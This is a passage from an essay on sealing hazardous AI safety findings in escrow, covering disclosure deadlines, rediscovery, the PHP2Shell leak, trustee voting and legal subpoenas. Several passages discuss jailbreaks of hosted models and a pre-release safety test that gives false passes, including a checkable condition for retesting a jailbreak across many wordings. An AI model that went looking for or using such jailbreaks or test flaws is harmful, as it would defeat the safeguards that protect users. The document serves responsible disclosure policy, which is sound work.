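| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| 2 years | 72% | 11% |

Extending the period from one year to two adds almost nothing in either case. A depositor would usually do better to help defenders work faster, for instance by sending them a tested fix with the warning.

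Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards came out best in 44% of them, a private period followed by publication in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and publication with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are weak evidence about the real world, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32% of cases, and with narrower ones in 8%. The paper lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated attackers take to obtain a substitute.

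Two of the simplifications matter especially for a deposit. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders make progress independently and at a steady rate, but a better AI model can give both the same new ability on the day it is released. The formula also leaves out leaks by the chosen defenders.

### Fixed deadlines

Security teams announce one standard delay for all flaws and make few exceptions. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

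| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Standard period | 45 days from the report | 90 days from the report, or 30 days after a patch that meets the deadline |
| Grounds for a longer period | The repair requires changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system | The vendor commits to a patch within 14 more days |
| Grounds for a shorter period | Attackers are using the flaw, or the threat is especially serious | Attackers are using the flaw, which cuts the deadline to 7 days |

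CERT/CC says that 45 days is hard for a large organisation to meet, and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. It also expects that if no responsible body published findings, researchers would publish them on their own to force vendors to act.

Google's researchers let vendors choose the disclosure date for more than a decade, and many repairs took over six months while some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). Results look much better under Project Zero's 90-day deadline. From February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day extension. The other 60 became public without a patch. These are the team's own figures, and vendors may have improved for other reasons over those ten years, but the results fit what Arora and colleagues predicted.

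A fixed period also avoids an argument over every flaw. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* recommends declaring the policy in advance so that nobody is surprised. To be credible, the deadline has to be kept even in hard cases. Google extended Project Zero's deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The longest extension, to 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers.

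AI has made the standard periods look too short for repairs, because maintainers can't fix flaws as fast as they are found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May 2026, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported to them, and some had asked it to slow down. But the periods also look too long, because other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw before the deadline. Anthropic is shortening its own periods for this reason.

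### Rediscovery

A 90-day delay makes sense if the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who knows about it. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this is no longer true, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. In April 2026, Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat wrote on a security mailing list that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaws before the embargo on them had ended. Greg KH (2026) replied in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that Linux kernel developers were seeing duplicate reports within the few days it took to fix a flaw.

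In a message titled *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, had been reported more than once. The mistaken reports so far had all been wrong in different ways. If that pattern holds elsewhere, correct findings are more likely to be rediscovered than mistaken ones.

These are impressions from a few busy developers, and nobody has checked whether their projects are typical. But the impressions probably understate the problem, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to report it. For the same reason, a depositor who hasn't heard of a rediscovery can't conclude that there hasn't been one.

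#### How outsiders rebuilt Google's circuits

Software flaws may be a poor guide to how long a research result stays secret, because they are plentiful and AI systems are good at finding them. Google's quantum circuits for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) are a closer comparison. In March 2026, the company withheld the circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof that it had them. About two months later, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits, which need nearly the same resources. *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) compares the two sets.

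| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher's versions need between 1% and 2% more qubits but about 11% fewer gates, and anyone can download his code.

He found the main idea in Google's own publications. The most resource-intensive part of the calculation is a multiplication, and a few months earlier, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm, Google had published a way to do such multiplications in less space. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, explains that his team at Google knew this when it released the proof. Gidney had wanted to publish the circuits, but some people objected that they might help attackers more than defenders. He accepted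 the proof as a compromise, though he writes that "we didn't expect the proofs to survive the year."

Gidney calls secrets "contagious" because keeping one means keeping others. To protect the circuits, Google would also have had to withhold the multiplication method, and therefore a paper that had nothing to do with code-breaking. Before sealing a finding, a depositor should therefore reread the group's earlier papers and consider what a specialist could work out from them.

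#### How fast do secrets fall?

Suppose, as an illustration, that half of the remaining secrets of this kind stop being secret every two months. A quarter would still be secret after four months, one in eight after six months, and only one in 512 after eighteen months, the length of the research group's deposit. These fractions depend heavily on the assumed rate.

| Half of the secrets fall every | Still secret after 6 months | Still secret after 18 months |
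|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1 in 8 | 1 in 512 |
| 6 months | 1 in 2 | 1 in 8 |
| 2 years | 84% | 59% |

One case cannot establish a rate. Even if secrets come out at a constant rate, a single one that lasted two months is statistically compatible with a half-life of 11 days to four and a half years. Google's circuits were also unusually exposed, because the main idea was already in print and several groups were working on the problem. Earlier secrets lasted from weeks (the uranium discovery of 1939) to years (Doeblin's mathematics).

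A depositor can still use a guess about the rate of rediscovery to choose a date. Suppose a month of secrecy has benefit b while nobody else knows the finding, and a month of delay does harm c. If others rediscover half of the remaining secret findings every H months, the expected monthly benefit falls to c after H × log₂(b/c) months. If b is eight times c, the deposit should open after six months when H is two months, and after eighteen when H is six. A completed repair would end the need for secrecy sooner. Nobody can measure b and c precisely, but the result is more sensitive to the speed of rediscovery than to the size of the hazard, because doubling b adds only H months to the delay, while doubling H doubles it.

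### Can a public notice give the secret away?

Anyone who reads a deposit's public notice learns that there is something to find.

Project Zero has been running a trial of such notices since July 2025. Willis (2025) announced that within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publish the vendor's name, the product, the date of the report and the date the 90 days expire. The notices were mainly meant to alert companies that build the affected software into their own products, since these companies are often slow to pass fixes on to users. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the extra pressure on vendors but worried about needless panic. New entries were still appearing on the page that lists the notices, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, in November 2026, some as brief as "macOS Frameworks" and two dates.

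Willis expected these notices to give attackers no material help, because everyone already assumes that complicated software has flaws. That argument is good for an operating system with millions of lines of code, but much weaker for a narrow research problem where nobody knows whether a solution exists.

Google's announcement about its circuits was of the second kind, since it named an exact problem and stated the resources the solution needed. Gidney thinks this made rediscovery more likely. It drew attention to a tiny field, where publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred, and someone is now setting up a public contest to improve on the circuits. Researchers also learned that a solution existed. He compares them to George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics as a student because he thought they were homework. He also says that criminals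 or governments can learn from a proof whom to threaten for the details. He now believes that Google should simply have published the circuits.

The dates give his view some support. Gidney found his improvement around the middle of 2025, and no outsider seems to have matched it in the roughly nine months before the announcement. Schrottenloher matched it two months afterward. But the multiplication method had been public only since the autumn, and he was already publishing on the same problem, so he might have done so just as quickly without the announcement.

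AI makes hints more valuable because it makes searching cheap. Suppose an AI system can search one program thoroughly for $5,000, and an attacker suspects that one of 400 programs has a serious flaw. Searching all of them would cost up to $2 million, but a notice that names the program reduces the cost to $5,000. An attacker who knows that the flaw exists also has good reason to keep searching after a hundred failures.

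#### The PHP leak

In October 2026, a secret about two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, leaked in roughly the form of a notice. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the underlying bug for two years. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the bugs found in 2024 went unrepaired because nobody could exploit them. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif worked out a usable attack with the help of an OpenAI model. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that a small group kept this quiet for about ten weeks while developers prepared a repair that touched some 200 files.

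PHP's developers planned to release the fix on the afternoon of 21 October. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' catalogue numbers, the affected versions and a severity score that turned out to be too high the day before. Calif then accidentally published a video of its own attack. On the morning of the release, another company shipped software that already contained the fix.

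The episode doesn't settle whether hints help attackers. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use the flaws to 17 October, three days before the forum post, so the post cannot have caused them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt that early. Either someone had found the flaws independently or word of them had already leaked from the group. Attacks became widespread only after the patches came out, when attackers could study the fix. The forum post appeared about a day before the patches, which left little time for anyone to exploit the hint.

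Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls. But Whittaker judged that websites had largely escaped mass hacking, and Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, later asked whether the security industry had overreacted.

The developers had reserved the right to release the repair early if details became public or attacks began. A deposit agreement should contain a similar clause, because secrecy after a leak mainly keeps the details from defenders. The custodian should also expect the risk of a leak to be greatest just before the opening, when more people have to know about the finding to prepare.

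#### Writing a safer notice

The research group's notice described its subject as "the reliability of a pre-release test". That may reveal too much, because several AI companies can have only a few such tests in common, and a capable AI system could examine each one. The group could instead publish only the hash, the custodian's name and the dates, and show the subject to a few trusted outsiders. A custodian with many deposits could list them together, so that a new entry would attract little attention. The group could also wait a few weeks before publishing anything, until the companies had received warnings and begun repairs.

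Each precaution makes it harder for the public to judge whether the delay is reasonable. Few people will campaign to open a deposit when they don't know what it is about. A sensible compromise is to publish a bare entry first and add a description of the subject at a later review, once the risk has fallen.

### What is different about AI safety findings

A jailbreak that works on one company's hosted model resembles an ordinary software flaw. The company can block the jailbreak for everyone at once, so a deadline of 30 to 90 days gives it time and a reason to act. The comparison does not hold for many other findings.

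Some flaws cannot be patched. If a technique removes the safeguards from a model whose weights are public, for example, the developer cannot recall the copies. Delay may still help if defenders use the time to build another protection, and the release condition should then name it. If no such protection is likely, controlled access is the better choice. A finding that a common safety test misleads its users may offer little help to anyone planning harm, but every month of secrecy leaves more people relying on the test.

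Many findings also affect several companies, which have to act together. A depositor who tells more of them gets more repairs but raises the risk of a leak. CERT/CC shares information before publication with trusted parties who can help, including vendors whose own products are safe. Project Zero by default refuses to share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. An AI safety finding about a shared test needs something closer to CERT/CC's approach, and therefore a longer holding period. Bagnall warns that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a software patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. Similarly, the first AI company to change its test could reveal the flaw to an observant rival or attacker.

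The useful life of an AI safety finding can be very short. Commey cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which the best freely downloadable models performed about as well at cyberattack tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Suppose a laboratory finds that its newest closed model has a dangerous cyberattack ability and seals the evidence for 18 months. At that pace, anyone could download a similarly capable model 11 to 14 months before the deposit opened. Defenders would have needed the evidence within the first few months.

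Some hazards grow with time. Nobody could exploit the PHP bugs in 2024, but two years later an AI model helped turn them into a working attack. A sealed result that looks only embarrassing today could also become dangerous, so a reviewer should consider what AI systems could do with it at the time of the review, rather than rely on the assessment made when the depositor sealed it.

For the research group, eighteen months is probably an acceptable outer limit, because several companies have to replace a test they all use. Waiting six months for the first review is harder to defend. If others uncover secrets of this kind as quickly as they uncovered Google's, they will probably know about the flaw by then. The trustees should check for signs of rediscovery every month and set each company a date within the first 90 days to show its progress.

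## Who should decide that a deposit may be opened?

If a deposit is to be opened after eighteen months, a clock is enough to settle when. If it is to be opened once every company has replaced a faulty test, somebody has to ask the companies, decide whether to believe them, and judge whether the replacement is any better. Navaie's disclosure ladder allows release "after risks reduce or mitigations exist", and the IBBIS scheme for biological data uses the phrase "when risks subside". Two honest people could disagree about whether either condition had been met, because a repair that protects one company's model may leave another's exposed, and some risk nearly always remains.

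### Conditions that people can check

A depositor can avoid many of these disputes by writing down in advance what evidence will count. The table gives three invented examples. The assessor is a specialist named in the agreement who has read the finding.

| Vague condition | Condition that someone can check |
|---|---|
| Mitigations exist | Every company on a sealed list has confirmed in writing that it no longer uses the test, and the assessor has confirmed that the replacement does not give the same false pass |
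| The jailbreak no longer works | The assessor has tried the method 300 times on the current version of each listed model, using at least 30 different wordings, and every attempt has failed |
| The finding has become public | Two of three named specialists agree that a competent researcher could reproduce the result from published material |

The number of attempts is set at 300 because, if the jailbreak still worked 1% of the time and the attempts were independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The attempts use different wordings because a company might block the original prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

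Even a carefully worded agreement leaves gaps. A company on the list could keep the deposit shut by never replying, so the agreement should let the assessor decide without hearing from any company that ignores two requests. A company might also go bankrupt, or sell the model to someone who has never heard of the agreement. The backstop date covers situations the drafters did not foresee.

A checkable condition also reduces the number of people who need to read the finding. Trustees can't judge whether "risks have fallen" unless they know what the risk is, and every extra reader could leak the finding. With the conditions in the table, only the assessor needs to read the finding, and the trustees vote on the assessor's report. The trustees then depend heavily on one person, so they should be able to appoint a second assessor if they doubt the first.

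### Information escrows

Lawyers and economists have studied conditional release in other settings. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes intermediaries who pass on sensitive information only under conditions the depositor set in advance. Most such intermediaries have little discretion. In one design for settling disputes, a buyer and a seller each submit a sealed price. If the buyer offers $100 and the seller would accept $80, the intermediary announces a sale at $90. If the offer is below the seller's price, the intermediary reveals neither.

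Ayres and Unkovic proposed using this idea for reports of sexual harassment. Victims are often reluctant to be the first to accuse someone, because a lone accuser is easier to discredit. A victim would leave a complaint with an intermediary, who would forward it only if somebody else accused the same person. An employee who suspects that an industry-wide safety test is unsound might likewise be willing to speak up with two others but not alone.

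The main drawback of opening deposits only when they match is that many are never opened. Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university where 10% of victims were willing to make the first open complaint. Adding an escrow that required two matching complaints raised the chance that the university would investigate a harassing professor from 27.3% to 31.2%, but about three-quarters of the escrowed complaints were never matched. Requiring three complaints left 97% unmatched.

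When they then assumed that 70% of victims would complain openly, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations, because some people who would have spoken out sealed their complaints instead. The inputs were informal guesses by professors and students, so the exact percentages mean little. But the pattern supports critics who fear that deposits would replace open publication. An escrow brings out more information when most people would otherwise stay silent, but it may bring out less if most would have spoken openly.

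Nebraska's experience shows how badly a matching condition can work in practice. From 2001 the state offered sealed settlement bids to people suing each other for money. They deposited 252 offers, but only one case settled. The state ended the programme in 2004.

#### Callisto

The American non-profit Callisto runs a matching escrow for survivors of sexual assault at universities. Universities provided the original version to their students, and it sent both reports to the university when two students named the same person, according to Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault*. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger (2026) explain that Callisto moved away from this model because universities put their reputations ahead of survivors. Since October 2023, anyone with an American university email address has been able to use the service directly.

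*Callisto* (Rajan, 2019) describes a system in which a survivor enters something that identifies the assailant, such as a social media handle. Only Callisto's lawyer can decrypt the entry, and only after another user has named the same person. The lawyer contacts each survivor separately and explains the options. The survivors then decide whether to meet, report together or do nothing.

A computer can easily tell whether two handles match, but Callisto still needs a person to check the reports. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger say that assailants often enter their own details, presumably to find out whether anyone has reported them. Ayres and Unkovic had anticipated this, and wanted the intermediary to be free to hold back a deposit made in bad faith, even if it met the formal condition.

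There is little evidence on results. Callisto says that users of its campus service were six times more likely to report an assault, but people who sign up for a reporting service may already be more inclined to report. Arrieta and Crivellini Eger repeat the figure without giving the number of matches. The mechanism has worked at least once. In 2024 Callisto published a statement from a student who found a match within months and joined others in a formal complaint to their university.

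A custodian with many AI deposits could match them against each other to detect rediscovery. If two laboratories deposited findings about the same flaw, the custodian could alert both sets of trustees that more than one group knew about it. Two papers about the same flaw share no identifier that a computer could compare, so depositors would have to label their findings from a standard list, and a trusted reader would have to examine likely matches. The method would also miss everyone who found the flaw but did not deposit it, including attackers.

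### Navaie's review committee

When no measurement or match can settle whether a finding is safe to release, people have to judge. In the code that contains the disclosure ladder, Navaie proposes that a committee decide each restriction. The committee would include at least the study's principal investigator, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject.

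A company could use its own safety team instead of the outside expert if the necessary knowledge was proprietary. It would still have to name an external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Claims used to justify releasing a model would go to a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that approve medical research on people.

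The committee would complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale;
2. how plausible the misuse is and how much harm it would do;
3. whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access would reduce the danger;
4. which level of the disclosure ladder applies;
5. the date or condition for considering wider release.

A missing part would be a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee would then publish the short log entry described earlier, with its members' names. Navaie expects naming members to make them more careful and give critics somebody to address. Critics could object that the restriction was too broad or had outlasted its review date, or that the committee was not independent enough. An objection would trigger a review by a second committee, at least half of whose members had taken no part in the original decision.

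This is much better than leaving the decision to a laboratory's managers, and a deposit agreement could adopt the form almost unchanged. The committee needs more work. The principal investigator would vote on whether to restrict their own research, which is a problem if the result is embarrassing. They know the material best and should give evidence, but somebody else should cast the vote. The "at least half" rule would also allow two original members to sit on an appeal committee of four and block any change. The appeal procedure has no deadline, so a restriction could continue while the second committee deliberated.

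Nobody appears to have tried the procedure. Navaie tested a different part of the code by having eight published alignment papers scored against its principles, and the scorers largely agreed. That suggests people can apply the scoring rules consistently, but it doesn't show whether a committee would make good decisions about secrecy.

### How many trustees should have to agree?

Suppose any one of five trustees could open the deposit alone. Even if all five were careful and public-spirited, the one most optimistic about the effects of opening it would decide when it opened. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It arises whenever several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on their own estimate of whether it would do good.

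In their model, each person's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the step would do harm, and each person has a probability p of wrongly thinking that it would help, the chance that at least one of N people takes it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

The chance that somebody takes the step approaches 100% as the number of people, N, grows. For example, if the step's true value is −1 and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the step worthwhile. With four people, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50%.

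Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the early history of fission. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a chain reaction might be possible and decided to tell nobody. Other physicists may have made the same choice. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and spoke to colleagues. By this account, his disclosure alone was enough to set off Britain's bomb project, however many others had stayed silent.

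A vote reduces the danger. Suppose that when a deposit should stay shut, each of the five trustees has a 10% chance of wrongly favouring release, and that when it should open, each has a 70% chance of voting to open it. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three wrongly favour release is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%.

The same method gives the results for other voting rules.

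| Votes needed to open | Chance of opening when it should stay shut | Chance of opening when it should open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 97% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 84% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 53% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 17% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful release, but it gives every trustee a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic person decides. On these invented figures, requiring three of five trustees to agree is a reasonable compromise. A depositor with a more dangerous finding might prefer four and accept that a justified release will often fail at the first vote.

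#### Repeated votes

The table describes a single vote. Trustees can vote again next month if they refuse to open a deposit, but they can't close it once they have opened it. If they voted every month for eighteen months and made independent errors each time, the chance of at least one wrongful release under the three-of-five rule would rise from 0.9% to about 14%. The true figure is probably lower, because people who voted no in March will often vote no in April for the same reasons.

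The trustees can still check for rediscovery every month, as long as they vote on release only when there is new evidence. They could also require two successive monthly votes in favour. On the same assumptions, that would reduce the chance of a wrongful release over eighteen months to about one in 800, but it would delay a justified release by at least a month.

#### Shared mistakes

The calculation also assumes that the trustees make mistakes independently. They may not, if they all trained in the same field, read the same misleading report or consulted the same AI model. Suppose that half the time all five share one judgement, with the same 10% chance of being wrong, and that otherwise they judge independently. The chance that three of five wrongly open the deposit is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.9%, or about 5%, roughly six times the figure in the table. Adding more trustees of the same kind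 would not bring it below 5%.

Asking several AI models may not provide much independence either. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. That figure does not apply directly to a vote on release, which has only one wrong answer, so the relevant measure is how often the models are wrong together. But it is a good reason not to count three models' agreement as three separate opinions.

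Trustees can also talk each other into a mistake. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), AI agents that can see one another's votes come under pressure to conform, especially when they have no way to check which answer is right. Human committees have the same problem. The trustees should therefore write down their votes and reasons privately before they meet. They should then discuss the case, because one of them may know something the others don't, before holding the binding vote.

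#### People outside the vote

A vote binds only the trustees. The depositor's staff could still publish the finding, and so could any other group that discovers it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people who can't confer should be more cautious than they would be alone. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero. With two people, the threshold rises to 0.54 times the typical error in an estimate, and with four it equals the typical error. A researcher who has independently found a flaw could follow this advice by asking why nobody else has published it. If a custodian has posted a public notice, the researcher can also ask the custodian before publishing.

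One objection to deferring to a group is that it would have stopped some people who were right to act alone. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of the officials with access to the papers would presumably have voted against releasing them. One reply is that people remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others. Another, more important for a deposit, is that the vote could include people outside the group with access. If all five trustees came from AI laboratories, a majority vote could entrench the suppression that the deposit was meant to prevent.

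### When trustees disagree or disappear

The lock determines whether a deposit opens if nobody acts. Under threshold secret sharing, a deposit never opens if three of the five trustees vanish, while a time lock opens regardless on its set date. Depositors should choose between these defaults deliberately.

Adoption law shows how much can depend on the default. Ayres and Unkovic counted about 30 American states with registries that could put adopted people in touch with their biological parents. About 22 treated a parent's silence as a refusal, while eight treated it as consent. A parent who never heard of the registry would remain anonymous in one state but be identifiable in another.

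People who fear suppression want the deposit to open if no one makes a decision. Neglect kept the Royal Society's envelopes shut for decades after the war, and a company could bury a result just as well by stalling. If the deposit opens by default, anyone who wants more secrecy has to argue for it before the date. People who fear the hazard want the deposit to stay shut unless the trustees agree to open it, because trustees can reverse a refusal but not a publication. A deposit that opens by default could also open because the trustees had disappeared for reasons unrelated to the risk, or because an attacker who wanted the finding had stopped them from meeting.

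The better default depends on how likely the finding is to remain dangerous. Let q be the probability that it is still too hazardous to publish on the backstop date, h the harm from opening it wrongly, and s the harm from keeping it shut wrongly. Opening is the better default when qh is less than (1 − q)s, that is, when

q < s/(s + h).

If wrongful release would do ten times as much harm as wrongful secrecy, the deposit should open by default only if q is below one in eleven, about 9%. A deposit describing a faulty test that companies can replace within months might well meet that standard after eighteen months, but one that would help someone build a weapon would not.

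The agreement needs separate rules for trustees who disagree and trustees who can't be found. If the trustees meet and fail to reach three votes, the deposit can stay shut until the next review, because they can still open it later. If they have disappeared, a deposit that stays shut may be lost for good. The agreement should therefore name substitutes and require the custodian to look for missing trustees well before the backstop date. Even a 10% chance that each trustee is unreachable lowers the chance that a justified release gets three votes from 84% to 73%.

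The trustees may also need the power to postpone the backstop date when a repair is nearly finished. Repeated postponements could defeat the purpose of the arrangement. A single extension of at most 90 days, approved by four votes and with published reasons, would deal with most late repairs. An extension would not work for a time lock that is already public.

### Who pays the custodian?

A custodian that charges by the year earns more the longer a deposit stays shut, while one that charges for opening has a reason to open it early. A single fee that covers everything up to the backstop date avoids both incentives.

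The hope of future business is harder to remove. A custodian that gets most of its income from three AI companies will hesitate to publish something that embarrasses one of them. Leaving the decision to the trustees helps, but the custodian can still be slow to arrange a review or answer a critic. It would be safer to have several unrelated funders, none of which could withdraw its money because of a particular deposit.

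Ayres and Unkovic recommend a strict legal separation between an escrow service and the institution whose members use it. They worry that an employer would press the service to search the complaints for other information, such as evidence of theft. They even suggest that the service might contract only with its depositors. An AI company could similarly pay into a shared fund for custodians without any right to see a deposit, learn who made it or dismiss the custodian.

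Independence from institutions can leave a custodian short of money. In September 2024, less than a year after its national launch, Callisto announced that it would probably have to close. Callisto (2024) said it needed $1 million, about a year's operating costs, and had stopped accepting new accounts. Its board voted either to merge with another organisation or to shut down, according to Callisto's *From Darkness to Light* (2024). Callisto's *a hero has emerged* explains that Arnold Ventures, a charitable funder already paying for a review of the service's legal counselling, provided emergency money. Within two months, Callisto had raised enough from its supporters to reopen the matching system.

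While Callisto's matching system was closed, no new entry could complete a match, so a lack of money had in effect suspended the release condition. If Callisto had found neither funding nor a partner, it would have deleted the data after giving users time to download their own records. That policy is right for private accounts of an assault, but deleting a safety finding would amount to suppression unless the deposit agreement had already named a successor.

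The trustees have interests too. A rival company's employee might want an embarrassing result to come out, a government official might want to keep it for official use, and a colleague of the depositor might want the credit. It is probably impossible to find five people who understand the subject and have no stake in it, but the depositor can choose people with different stakes, so that those who share an interest never hold three votes. At least one trustee should represent people who would be exposed to the hazard or who rely on the faulty test. All trustees should declare their interests publicly and step aside for a substitute when a decision affects their employer.

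### Can the depositor change its mind?

The French Academy lets an author take back a sealed envelope. For harassment complaints, Ayres and Unkovic preferred a rule that would let the depositor have a complaint forwarded at any time but not withdraw it for the first year or two. They thought that people would take an irrevocable complaint more seriously and would be less likely to deposit one briefly just to see whether it matched another. They preferred this rule only by "a slight margin", because a ban on withdrawal might also discourage people from depositing at all.

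The same rule suits safety research, with some changes. A depositor that can withdraw its finding has promised very little, so it should not be able to do so once the public notice appears. Some companies will refuse to deposit findings on those terms.

The agreement also needs to limit early release. Releasing a hazardous finding early may help attackers, unlike forwarding a harassment complaint early, which usually helps the public. The depositor probably has its own copy and could publish it, so the agreement can't rely on the locks to prevent early release. It can require the depositor to give the trustees and the affected companies 30 days' notice before publishing, except when attackers are already using the flaw.

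Researchers will also discover mistakes in work they have already sealed. If depositors could replace the file, a company could swap a damaging paper for a harmless one and call it a correction. The depositor should instead add a dated correction with its own hash and leave the original untouched, so that readers eventually see both. If the correction shows that the finding was false, the trustees can treat that as a reason to open the deposit early, since a false finding may pose no hazard.

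When a trustee leaves, the remaining trustees should choose a replacement from a list that the depositor published at the start. The depositor should not make the choice itself, because three of the five trustees might resign over several years, and a company that filled those places could decide every later vote.

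## Can the law force a deposit open or keep it shut?

Trustees can vote to keep a deposit shut, but a court can order whoever holds the file or the key to hand it over. A court can also forbid publication after the trustees have voted to publish. No court seems to have ruled on an escrowed AI safety finding, so the evidence comes from other kinds of sealed material.

### The Belfast Project

In 2001, Boston College began recording interviews with former members of paramilitary groups in Northern Ireland. What they said could send them or their former comrades to prison. According to the appeals court opinion in *In re Request from the United Kingdom* (Lynch, 2012), interviewees signed an agreement that restricted access to the recordings until their deaths and stated that "the ultimate power of release shall rest with me". The project's leaders decided that the recordings would be safe only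 in the United States, and the college kept them in the "Treasure Room" of its library.

The college could not keep this promise. Before the project started, the college's librarian warned the project's director, the journalist Ed Moloney, that the college might be unable to refuse a court order. Moloney's own contract required him to give interviewees guarantees only "to the extent American law allows", but the agreements the interviewees signed left those words out.

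In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with Brendan Hughes and another man, both of whom had since died. News reports also revealed that Dolours Price, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) who was still alive, had given an interview and admitted a part in several killings, including that of Jean McConville, whom the IRA abducted and murdered in 1972. The British authorities asked for American help under a treaty on criminal investigations. Boston College received subpoenas in May 2011 for the interviews with Hughes and Price, and in August for every interview that contained information about McConville's death.

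The college handed over the Hughes interviews because his agreement protected them only while he lived. It contested the other subpoenas and lost in the trial court. It appealed the order to produce everyone else's interviews, but not the order for Price's. Moloney and one of his interviewers, Anthony McIntyre, brought a separate challenge. The appeals court rejected it in July 2012, holding that a broken promise of confidentiality is not by itself an injury that lets researchers block a criminal subpoena.

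The college did better with its own appeal. Torruella (2013), in a second *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, rejected the government's argument that judges had to enforce such subpoenas automatically. The trial judge had ordered the college to produce 85 interviews, but the appeals court read them and found that only 11 were relevant to the murder. It still refused to apply a stricter test of relevance to confidential research. In July 2013 the college released several tapes to the police in Northern Ireland, according to Berkman Buzz, a Harvard newsletter.

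The tapes were poor evidence. Police arrested the politician Gerry Adams and released him without charge, according to an interview with McIntyre in The Pensive Quill (2019). Prosecutors charged another man, Ivor Bell, with soliciting the murder, and relied on two of the interviews. O'Hara (2019) excluded both in *R v Ivor Bell*. The judge reasoned that a man who expected no scrutiny until after his death might have felt as free to lie or settle scores as to tell the truth. The interviewer was also biased, and the college had never set up the committee meant to oversee the project. The prosecution offered no further evidence and the jury acquitted Bell, according to the Public Prosecution Service's *PPS statement regarding the acquittal of Ivor Bell*.

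A custodian of safety research should therefore promise secrecy only as far as the law allows, and state that limit in the document the depositor signs. It can also promise to tell the trustees about any demand, to ask the court to keep the material confidential, and to challenge a demand that is too broad. The college's appeal kept 74 interviews from the police.

### What encryption and foreign trustees change

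After the Belfast case, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain proposed "time-capsule cryptography" to protect archives from subpoenas. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Time Capsule Encryption* describes a project to spread secrets among several archives until a date or event. The lawyer Ted Folkman pointed out in Letters Blogatory's *Belfast Project* that ordinary encryption achieves little, because a court can order the keyholder to produce the key. Splitting the key among several people, or locking it until a date, makes it harder for a court to find anyone who can comply.

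Neither method prevents a court from questioning people. McIntyre had heard the confessions, so a court could have ordered him to repeat them even if nobody could open the recordings. Researchers who seal a paper also know what it says, and they often have notes, drafts and the original data. For most deposits, it would be easier for a court to get the information from the depositor than to force the deposit open.

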